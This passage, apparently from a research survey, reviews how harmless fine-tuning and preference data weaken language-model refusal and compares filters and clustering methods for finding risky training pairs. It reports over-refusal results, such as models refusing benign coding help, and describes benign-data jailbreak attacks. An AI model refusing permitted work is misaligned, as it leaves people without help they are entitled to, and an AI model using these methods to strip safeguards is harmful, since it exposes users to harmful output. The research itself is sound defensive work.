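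Harmless data can clearly weaken refusal, including in recent models, but the size of the effect varies widely even for the same model and dataset. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and measured a harmful response rate of 3.3%, while He and colleagues found 41.0% with random GSM8K examples. The two teams used different training set-ups, test requests and judges. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that GSM8K did substantial damage in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did.

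### Resemblance to harmful data

One explanation is that some harmless examples change the parameters in the same direction as harmful ones. The Bi-Anchoring results support this, since the score predicted which examples would weaken refusal. However, the measured similarities were very small. The average cosine similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists and −0.04 for random samples.

Guo and colleagues tested whether harmless examples do damage because they resemble harmful ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. The harmful response rate exceeded 52% in every version of the model they tried, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. They conclude that resemblance affects the severity of the damage but isn't necessary for it. This is good evidence that harmless data in general can do damage, but it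 is a weaker test of Bi-Anchoring because their ranking, as they describe it, used only a harmful anchor. He and colleagues had already found that the lowest-ranked examples in such a ranking aren't safe. Guo's team also tested a method that looks for examples with unusual gradients, and in one of the three versions of the model, the examples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones.

Fine-tuning on examples from either end of a ranking can weaken refusal more than fine-tuning on a random sample. This happened in the single-anchor test on Llama 2 and again when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, ranked the Dolly dataset with Bi-Anchoring for Llama-3-8B. The 1,000 highest-ranked examples gave a harmful response rate of 79.3% and the 1,000 lowest-ranked gave 55.5%, compared with 37.0% for random ones. Examples within each end tend to be alike, so their updates accumulate,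 and this similarity may cause some of the damage. Comparing these sets with equally uniform sets from the middle of the ranking would test this.

The Bi-Anchoring score can be rewritten as $\langle g(z),\, g_{\mathrm{harm}} - g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle$, which measures how far an example pushes the model from refusing towards answering. A recipe and a harmful answer may therefore resemble each other on this measure simply because both answer the question. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in Llama-3-8B's activations. After harmless fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, so the model could still distinguish them, but the activations on harmful prompts had moved towards those typical of compliant responses.

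Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B's parameters while training it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The parameters moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them. A reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. Damage can therefore build up for some time before a safety test detects it. The direction of the movement is less conclusive, because the team derived the harmful direction from SFT on harmful answers but the opposing "safety" direction from DPO. Any two SFT runs may move the parameters in partly the same direction, whatever the data.

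### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusal is fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. This could explain why so few examples are enough to weaken refusal, which resemblance doesn't. On a standard set of harmful requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, a response almost always continues as a refusal, and a model can learn to continue it that way from ordinary text, without safety training.

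To show this, they took the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, and made each response start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also measured how much the base and safety-trained models' probability distributions differed (the KL divergence) at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small for later ones. So once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model was almost as likely to continue it as the base model was.

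This explains why fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusal. It teaches the model to start with the substance of an answer, and if the model does the same for harmful requests, little later in the response stops it from complying. This may also explain the effect of lists, which tend to start with the same few characters whatever the question, so their training updates reinforce one another. He et al. similarly suggest that training on lists may lead the model to open with a first list item instead of an apology.

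The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that protected the first tokens during fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues multiplied the usual training gradient at each token position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the training token $y_t$ becomes more probable than it was originally. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after the fifth. If the log-probability of a token has risen by 1, its weight is 0.24 among the early tokens and 0.95 among the later ones, so learning slows sharply at the start of the response and continues almost normally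 afterwards.

When fine-tuning was limited in how much it could change the first five tokens of a response, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues gave a harmful response rate of 3.2% instead of 23.4%, while the quality score for the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. For database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%, again with little loss of quality. On GSM8K, the restriction reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, perhaps because the opening of a solution matters more in mathematics. Most of the damage to Llama 2's safety thus depended on changes to those first five tokens. The harmful response rate of Gemma-1.1-7B hardly rose on any of the three tasks even without the restriction, so this weakness varies between models.

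Guo and colleagues also find that models can still refuse after harmless fine-tuning. In one model, starting responses with a short apology lowered the harmful response rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another, with less safety training, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words aren't always enough. After a fine-tuning run of 100 examples, further training on ten refusals brought the rate down to 0%. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had earlier mixed 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The order may matter, since the harmless answers in the mixture kept counteracting the refusals, whereas in the later experiment the refusals came last.

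Guo's team places the failure in the model's last layers, which they think determine whether a request recognised as harmful gets a refusal or an answer. In one test, they copied the final layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for a refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final activation determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the change had taken place. They have better evidence from the loss on refusals, which became 11.2 times as sensitive to parameter changes in the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for a science-question task.

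### Learning to override refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues propose that harmless data weakens refusal when it trains the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning on a harmful request with a harmful answer replaces a refusal with an answer, and so does fine-tuning on an answer to a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses. The researchers call what the model learns a "safety offset" and argue that it can spread from harmless requests to harmful ones.

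They say this happens only if the model has a strong initial tendency to refuse the training requests and can't learn the new answers through a shortcut. To test this, they altered harmless instructions so that Llama-3.1-8B often refused them, and kept the original harmless answers as training targets. The alterations followed a predictable pattern, which the model could learn to ignore, in some versions but not in others.

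When the altered instructions had a predictable pattern, the model initially refused 64% to 100% of them, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% to 17% of harmful requests. Without a pattern, versions with initial refusal rates of 33%, 43% and 91% led the model to fail to refuse 11%, 32% and 69% of harmful requests, respectively. The clearest comparison is between two versions with similar initial refusal rates, 94% with a pattern and 91% without. After training, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests with the first version and 69% with the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much.

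For their main experiment, the researchers built one dataset for each model, pairing reworded harmless requests with their original answers. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged none of the examples. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to the 520 harmful instructions, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Reworded harmless data | Openly harmful data |
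|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The effect was larger when the model initially refused more of the training requests. From the same 100 source examples, the researchers made four sets of reworded requests, which Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training on these sets, the model's harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The answers were identical in all four sets, so they can't explain the difference.

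When the proportion of reworded examples in a 1,000-example mixture increased from 10% to 100%, the proportion of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 11% to 94%. Most of that rise occurred after reworded examples exceeded 70% of the mixture. The harmfulness score rose only from 1.33 to 2.47, because many responses without a refusal phrase are vague or useless rather than harmful.

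The SFT loss gives a reason to expect this pattern. At each position, the model gives every possible token a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training on a target token lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the model would start with "Sorry" with probability 0.9, training on an answer that starts differently lowers the score of "Sorry" 900 times as strongly as it would if the probability were 0.001. Training on a harmless request that the model already answers therefore has very little direct effect on refusal.

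The safety-offset account is limited because most ordinary data contains few requests that a model refuses. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples that He et al. selected, so a safety offset can't easily explain the damage those examples did to earlier models. The account better describes data meant to reduce over-refusal, which consists of requests that a model wrongly refuses.

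Preference training with DPO pushes against refusals in a way that SFT does not. Every DPO pair starts with the same weight, so it trains the model away from the rejected refusal even if the model would have answered anyway. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found that a few harmless preference pairs that favour answers over refusals can lower refusal broadly, including on harmful requests. A dataset such as Dolci could therefore weaken refusal through harmless pairs as well as through pairs that prefer compliance with harmful requests.

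### Filters for harmless data

A content classifier can't find the examples that weaken refusal if they contain nothing harmful, so researchers have built filters that use the model's losses, gradients or activations on each example.

SEAL, a loss-based filter, trains a separate ranking model to favour examples that help with the task without raising the loss on safety data. This measures the outcome of interest directly, but requires a lot of safety data and repeated training. The gradient-based filters Bi-Anchoring and GradSafe estimate the effect of a single training step on each example. They need no ranking model, but computing gradients is slow, and in models with billions of parameters, much of each gradient is noise. Filters based on activations, also called representations, need the least compute because they only run the model forwards. However, an activation describes the example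 rather than what the model will learn from it, which may be why He and colleagues' activation score failed on GSM8K.

DataShield, the filter by Zhang and colleagues, uses activations but measures a shift instead of closeness to harmful examples. It first takes 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant response and a refusal, and averages the activations over the tokens of each response. Subtracting the mean for refusals from the mean for compliant responses gives a compliance vector $v$ at each layer. DataShield then selects the layer where the two kinds of response are furthest apart along $v$ relative to the spread within each kind. Finally, it scores each training example by

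$$\mathrm{CSS} = \left(h(y') - h(y)\right)\cdot v$$

where $h(y')$ is the average activation on the training response, $h(y)$ the average on the response that the model would have given by itself, and $v$ has length 1. A high score means that the training response is more compliant than the model's own. Generating a response to every prompt would be expensive, so in practice the method replaces $h(y)$ with the activation on the prompt's last token.

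To compare the filters, the team took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest risk scores and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful responses to a set of direct harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 11.0%. The times are for scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama-3-8B.

| Filter | Signal | Scoring time | Alpaca | Dolly |
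|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| GradSafe | Gradient | 6.5 hours | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Bi-Anchoring | Gradient | 3.5 hours | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAL | Loss | 40 hours (two GPUs) | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| LARF | Activation | 10 minutes | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| DataShield | Activation | 30 minutes | 32.5% | 47.0% |

DataShield gave the lowest rates of harmful responses and needed about half the memory of Bi-Anchoring. LARF, an earlier activation-based filter, scored examples faster, but it needs a separate round of tests to choose its layers. Even with DataShield, the model was about three times as likely to respond harmfully after fine-tuning on Alpaca as it was before, and over four times as likely after fine-tuning on Dolly. One would expect this if many ordinary examples each weakened refusal a little.

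Several of the Dolly results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, although the Llama 3.1 figures don't have this problem. In a separate test, SEAL's figures for its most and least risky examples are also almost all the same. The filtering comparison has no run with a random 20% of the data removed, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right examples. It also measures only safety, though removing useful answers could make the model worse at its task.

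Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods identify only the most extreme examples and give little information about those in the middle. Their method gives every example a continuous score. For each weight matrix, it measures how far the parameter update that the example would cause points in the harmful direction, minus how far it points in the safe one, then adds up these differences across all matrices. They report that the method works across model architectures and sizes, and that scores computed for LoRA also apply to full fine-tuning. The calculation is close to Bi-Anchoring, but its directions come from complete training runs instead of a few example gradients, so those runs have to be done first.

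The filters also differ in which data they flag as risky. He and colleagues found mainly lists and mathematics, while DataShield gave its highest scores in Dolly to brainstorming and open-ended questions with long answers, and its lowest to classification and questions about a supplied text. Requests for ideas often produce lists, so the findings partly overlap, but the higher scores for long answers may also come from DataShield's scoring method. Some of its high-scoring examples aren't entirely harmless. In one, the user asks how to trick a parent into believing that the user is too ill for school, and the answer explains how to fake a fever. A developer with a strict policy would call that overcompliance and remove the example based on its content alone.

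## Grouping training prompts by their text

The filters for harmless data score training examples one at a time. To find out what the risky examples have in common, a developer can group them, most simply by the text of their prompts. This doesn't require activations or gradients from the model being trained, and it works best when the pairs that reward compliance share a subject.

### The compliance share of a group

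An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into $k$ groups, a number that the developer chooses. It starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing, which reduces the total squared distance

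$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2$$

where $C_j$ is the set of vectors in group $j$ and $\mu_j$ is its centre. The chosen and rejected labels play no part in this.

Next, a language model names each group from a sample. The prompt for this step in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also includes similar examples from outside the group, so that the name excludes them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which sorts chatbot conversations from four countries, then uses a judge model to assess whether ten conversations from each group belong together and fit the group's name.

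Only the last step uses the preference labels. A judge model marks each response as a refusal or a compliant answer, and the developer keeps the pairs that contain one of each. The group's compliance share is the proportion of these pairs in which the compliant answer was chosen.

In a hypothetical group of 400 pairs, the prompts ask for crude jokes about real people. In 240 of the pairs, one response complies and the other refuses. The other 160 are excluded from the calculation because both responses comply or both refuse. The compliant response is preferred in 180 of the 240 pairs, or 75%, compared with 40% in the rest of the dataset.

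With 240 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 80%, so chance can't explain the gap. Shares measured in small groups are less reliable. If the true share were 40%, a group with eight such pairs would still reach 75% or more about one time in twenty, so a developer who checked hundreds of small groups would find several false alarms. A group's size also affects how much it changes the model. The joke group has 84 more compliance-preferring pairs than the 96 expected at a share of 40%. A group with 10,000 refuse-or-comply pairs and a share of only 45% has 500 more than expected, and could well do more damage.

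As with single pairs, a high share is a warning only if the requests are harmful.

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026), a close precedent, sorts prompts into 30 groups by k-means and calculates preference statistics for each, but it compares two models rather than refusal and compliance. It also moves the members of very small groups to the nearest large one, which makes the statistics steadier but could hide a small harmful group. All three works group prompts for purposes other than training, so none includes a retraining test. To test the joke group's effect, a developer would have to repeat DPO without it.

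### Pairs on one topic with opposite labels

A group can have an unremarkable share because it mixes pairs that prefer compliance with pairs that prefer refusal, like the mocking poem and the mocking speech with opposite labels in the OLMo 2 data. If a group held 120 pairs of each kind, its share would be 50%, and a developer might overlook the 120 compliance-preferring pairs. Bhalla and colleagues, who group data by SAE features, point out that a refusal count for a whole dataset doesn't show whether the labels reward refusals in the right contexts. A count for one topic doesn't show this either.

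Adding the responses to the embedded text doesn't necessarily help. In his MIT master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Kostolansky (2024) clustered 5,000 preference pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. He tried two kinds of embedding. The first covered the whole pair, with the chosen and rejected responses marked and a question about the labeller's reasons at the end. For the second, he embedded the conversation once with each response and subtracted the rejected version's embedding from the chosen version's.

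GPT-4 Turbo then wrote principles for each cluster from ten of its pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used them to predict the preferred response in 30 others. Average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3% across the settings, where random guessing would give 50%. The best cluster reached 83.3% (25 of 30 pairs), but the best of ten clusters could score that high by luck.

Kostolansky read the clusters and found that they followed the topics of the conversations, not the preferences. He concluded that the approach had failed to extract the principles behind the data. In a second experiment, he relabelled 10,000 pairs, half by a principle about harmlessness and half by one about helpfulness. Nearly every cluster contained about equal numbers from each half. This second result is weaker evidence because the two principles often favour the same response, which leaves nothing to separate. He validated the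 principles only by predicting labels and did not retrain a language model.

### The choice of the number of groups

A different $k$ can hide a suspicious group. Suppose a smaller $k$ merges the 240 refuse-or-comply pairs about crude jokes with 760 pairs about ordinary comedy, whose share is 40%. The merged group's share is 48.4%, which few developers would investigate. If a larger $k$ instead splits the joke group into twelve groups of 20 pairs, each share has a margin of error of about 19 points.

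Researchers choose $k$ in several ways, none of which uses the preference labels. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tries a range of values and picks one by the silhouette score. For a single item, this score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the item's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A high average score means that the groups are compact and well separated. They can be so without differing at all in their compliance share.

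*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* starts with 500 groups per country and merges similar ones, using a cutoff that the researchers chose by eye to get about 50 topics. The final counts ranged from 36 to 53. This method suits a survey of what people talk about, but merging could hide a rare kind of harmful request inside a larger group. For finding harmful clusters, it seems safer to calculate the share at several values of $k$ and to look at the small groups before merging them.

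No value of $k$ helps much if the trigger is unrelated to the topic. OLMo 2's distractors, such as a word limit in brackets, can follow a request about anything. Suppose that 10% of the refuse-or-comply pairs in every topic group include a word limit, and that compliance is the preferred response in 90% of these and 40% of the others. Compliance is then the preferred response in 45% of the pairs in every group, so no group stands out. Sorting the same pairs by whether the prompt sets a word limit would show the difference, but the developer would first have to think of checking for word limits.

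### Searching for unintended behaviour with SURF

Describing each prompt by many short attributes avoids having to guess which one matters. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, have a language model read each prompt and write statements such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that a model also learns to treat incidental features of a chunk as cues for that behaviour. They found it hard to separate meaning from form when they embedded whole prompts, and embedding one attribute at a time worked much better.

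Their first tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), looks for prompts on which a finished model misbehaves. It needs a written description of the failure, called a rubric, and the ability to send the model prompts. In each round it typically generates 360 prompts. For each one, it draws up to five attributes at random from a large pool, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

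$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind it. An attribute behind two kept prompts that scored 90 and 70 has a weight of 160, so the next round draws it twice as often as one behind a single prompt that scored 80. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each search ends up in a different region, the team typically ran 15 in parallel.

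One of the five rubrics was about refusing a benign request. Of the 75 results SURF returned for each model, unwarranted refusals made up 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, 97% for Tulu 3, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a PHP function called "purchaseVoucher" because the names in the code suggested financial fraud.

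The search keeps the worst cases it finds, so these percentages don't measure refusal rates in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version, and the failure rate was generally in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation, greatly reduced the failures.

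All of this concerns over-refusal, and the team didn't search for overcompliance. A rubric could describe overcompliance, for example as answering a harmful request that comes with a formatting instruction. The attributes came from the prompts in Tulu 3's SFT data, so a trigger absent from those prompts would be hard to find. SURF also doesn't identify which training examples caused a failure, so researchers would need another method to identify some before they could test its results by retraining.

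### Tracing a failure to training data with TURF

The team's second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from one bad response and looks for the prompt feature that triggered it. As preparation, a language model writes ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every response in Tulu 3's SFT data. With about 940,000 examples, this gives some 9.4 million prompt attributes. K-means sorts their embeddings into 25,000 clusters, so "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. The response attributes stay unclustered. TURF then takes four steps:

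1. A judge model describes the bad response in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which has the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. (A single judge with the rubric tended to give unhelpful descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".)
2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
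3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among them.
4. It assigns the attributes of the failing prompt to their nearest clusters. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tulu 3, for example, sometimes responds with unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset. Clustering by topic could easily miss this, because formal wording is a matter of style.

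Small groups of prompts can also affect a model's behavior. Only 220 prompts, about 0.02% of the SFT data, teach Tulu 3 who made it, yet the model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. In a clustering with 50 topics, a group of that size would almost certainly be merged into a larger one.

Unlike the compliance share, the count doesn't account for how common the attribute is overall. If 60% of all training prompts had some attribute, about 600 of any 1,000 retrieved examples would have it, even if it triggered nothing. Most of the 25,000 clusters are far too small for this to matter, but a few broad ones could produce false leads. Dividing each count by the attribute's frequency in the whole dataset would correct for this.

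The paper links refusals to particular training examples in one case, which didn't require TURF. Using SURF, the team found that Tulu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of the SFT data turned up several examples that refuse to give technical details of the phone, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model may have learned to refuse questions about the phone instead. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by retraining the model without those examples.

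### Retraining tests of prompt features

Murray and colleagues did test two other findings by retraining. The first concerns CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches Tulu 3 to push back against users. Around 250 of the prompts ask about inventions that never happened; one, for example, asks when James Watt invented the airplane. The responses correct the mistake. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

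The team trained models with varying numbers of these corrections and of examples that answer true invention questions normally. Using fewer corrections or more normal answers reduced false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of false claims in every case. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also lowered the rate of false denials, so the 250 prompts are not the only cause.

The second test was simpler. Tulu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in over 100,000 of its training examples. When the team removed the phrase from the data, the retrained model never used it. Adding more two-part problems without the phrase made the model use it less often.

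These experiments are good evidence that a shared prompt feature in the training data can trigger a behaviour, and that a developer can weaken the link without deleting all the data behind it. Denying a true fact is similar to refusing a safe request, since both resist the user needlessly. It is less clear that the results apply to harmful compliance, which the team didn't test.

TURF also covers only SFT data, while distractor-triggered compliance in OLMo 2 arose during DPO. Murray and colleagues followed three learned habits through Tulu 3's later training. The habits generally persisted, but they sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, with no clear pattern. The team suggests the preference data might explain these shifts.

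One way to extend the method to preference pairs is to calculate the compliance share for each cluster of prompt attributes instead of each topic. A request for an insult in under 50 words would count towards both the insult and word-limit clusters. In the invented dataset where every topic had a share of 45%, the word-limit cluster would have a share of 90%. Retraining with only those pairs removed or changed would test whether the word limit is the cause.

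### Features and principles in plain language

Two other methods produce short lists of statements about the data instead of topic groups. These lists are easier to read than 25,000 clusters, but both methods discard rare patterns by default.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that describes texts with yes-or-no features, such as "text x implies a misunderstanding". Bravansky and colleagues developed it partly because clustering results depend so much on the number of clusters. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. K-means groups near-duplicate features, and the method keeps one at random from each group. It then builds a final list by repeatedly adding the feature that most helps a language model predict the texts. A text can have any number of features, such as one for its topic and another for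 its word limit.

Bravansky and colleagues extracted 50 features from 1,000 preferred responses in the preference dataset hh-rlhf. GPT-4 scored responses on each feature, and a linear model used the scores to predict which response people preferred. The linear model was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a model that used 14 features written by experts. On a second dataset, SHP, the extracted features did better than the expert ones, with 67.9% against 65.9%. So the extracted features capture much of what people prefer, but the team didn't use them to alter a dataset and retrain a language model.

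The method has two drawbacks for finding overcompliance. It selects features that help predict the text, which may not be the ones that explain the labels. It also drops features present in under 5% of texts. In the OLMo 2 preference data, that would exclude any pattern found in fewer than about 18,900 pairs, although a developer can lower the threshold.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with the same name as Kostolansky's but with the steps in reverse order. The name refers to Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. Both methods try to recover such a list from existing preferences. Kostolansky clusters pairs and then explains each cluster, while Findeis and colleagues first have a language model explain each pair with principles such as "select the more polite output". They then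 cluster the principles, keep one at random from each cluster and test how well it predicts the labels. Pairs on different topics can therefore support the same principle. Kostolansky himself proposed this order as a fix for his clusters, which grouped pairs by topic.

The method produces a short list of principles, which the team tests by giving it to a language model and asking the model to reproduce the original labels. In one experiment they reversed the labels of AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, so that the worse response counted as better. A judge model agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. In a larger version with 324 pairs to learn from, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore uncover preferences that a developer wouldn't expect, which is necessary for finding pairs that favor compliance over refusal. But the experiments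 measure only how well the principles reproduce labels. The team didn't retrain a language model on the pairs to see what it would learn.

By default, Findeis and colleagues drop principles relevant to less than 10% of the data. A principle like "prefer an answer to a refusal" would be lost if few pairs contained a refusal, unless the developer first selected pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. Choosing a principle at random from each cluster can also hide what else the cluster contains if the chosen one is too specific. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many principles were too specific, including one that favoured responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

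## Grouping training pairs by how they change a model's activations

Xiao and Aranguri group training pairs by activations rather than by the text of prompts. Groups based on text can mix pairs that reward opposite behaviours, and can miss a trigger unrelated to the topic. Their discovery method measures how DPO changed a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then searches for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same way. The developer doesn't need to specify a behaviour in advance.

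### Vectors for behaviours and for training pairs

Suppose that the SFT checkpoint gives the response $r_0$ to a test prompt $p$, and the DPO checkpoint gives $r_1$. The behaviour-change vector is

$$b(p) = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

For a training pair with prompt $x$, chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the datapoint vector is

$$d(x) = \bar a(x, y_c) - \bar a(x, y_r)$$

In both formulas, $\bar a$ is the SFT checkpoint's activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. The checkpoint can process any text, so it can produce activations even for responses it would never write.

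The subtraction removes much of what two responses to the same prompt have in common, such as their subject. A pair in which a mocking poem is preferred to an apology may then look similar to one in which a crude story is preferred to an apology. Subtraction alone may not be enough, since Kostolansky also subtracted text embeddings and his clusters still followed topics. Xiao and Aranguri go further and describe each pair by how well it matches a range of actual changes in the model.

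Both vectors come from the SFT checkpoint because DPO changes the model's parameters. The same sentence produces somewhat different activations before and after training, so subtracting across checkpoints would mix the change in the response with the change in the parameters. The SFT checkpoint is also where training on the pairs begins.

They also tested using the DPO checkpoint to process $r_1$. For the harmful behaviour, the two versions of the averaged vector had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the layer, so the choice hardly alters the direction. Adding the mixed version to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses to requests with a distractor from near zero to 19%, compared with 29% for the SFT-only version. This test somewhat favours the SFT-only vector because they altered the SFT model.

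### The similarity matrix

The next step is to calculate the cosine similarity between every behaviour-change vector and every datapoint vector. For example, a harmful request that the model used to refuse and now answers might have the behaviour-change vector (3, 4), which has length 5. For a datapoint vector (6, 8), which has length 10, the cosine is (3 × 6 + 4 × 8)/(5 × 10) = 1. For (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and for (−3, −4) it is (−9 − 16)/25 = −1.

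A cosine of 1 means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the new response differs from the old one, so training on that pair should push the model towards the change. At 0, the pair has no apparent connection with this change, though it may match another. At −1, the pair favours the model's old behaviour, so training on it should work against the change.

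The table adds a second harmful request and a greeting to which the model now gives a longer reply. In the pairs, an answer is preferred to a refusal, a long reply to a short one, and a refusal to an answer.

| Test prompt | Answer preferred (6, 8) | Long reply preferred (4, −3) | Refusal preferred (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful request (5, 5) | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.99 |
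| Greeting (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Real matches are much weaker. When Xiao and Aranguri compared the OLMo 2 training pairs with the averaged vector for the harmful behaviour, the highest cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was −0.63. Both are still large for vectors with 4,096 entries, since two directions chosen uniformly at random would nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, so chance matches between real vectors can be larger.

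### Ward's method

With hundreds of rows and columns in random order, the matrix looks like noise. Xiao and Aranguri reorder both with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. It treats each row as a list of numbers, one for each training pair, and starts with every row as its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between rows and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the increase is

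$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of rows in $A$. In the table, merging the two harmful requests costs 0.01, while merging the greeting with either of them costs at least 1.35. The method therefore joins the harmful requests first. Adding the greeting to them afterwards costs 1.90, and such a large jump suggests that the greeting belongs in a group of its own.

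The same procedure sorts the columns. The columns for the pair whose preferred response is an answer and the pair whose preferred response is a refusal are furthest apart, because their similarities to the harmful requests have opposite signs. Grouping by topic could easily have put these two pairs together.

Clustering 500 rows takes 499 merges and produces a tree, so unlike with k-means, the developer doesn't have to choose the number of groups beforehand. But the method never undoes a merge. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, call such step-by-step merging a heuristic, because guaranteeing the best grouping would take an impractically long search. They also warn that common software packages implement the method differently. Some expect squared distances, and giving them plain distances can produce a very different tree.

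Xiao and Aranguri then draw the reordered matrix as a heatmap, with blue for positive similarities and orange for negative ones. Groups appear as blocks of colour, which a person has to interpret.

### Four groups in OLMo 2

For OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, the rows were random user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the columns were random pairs from the DPO data. Four groups stood out.

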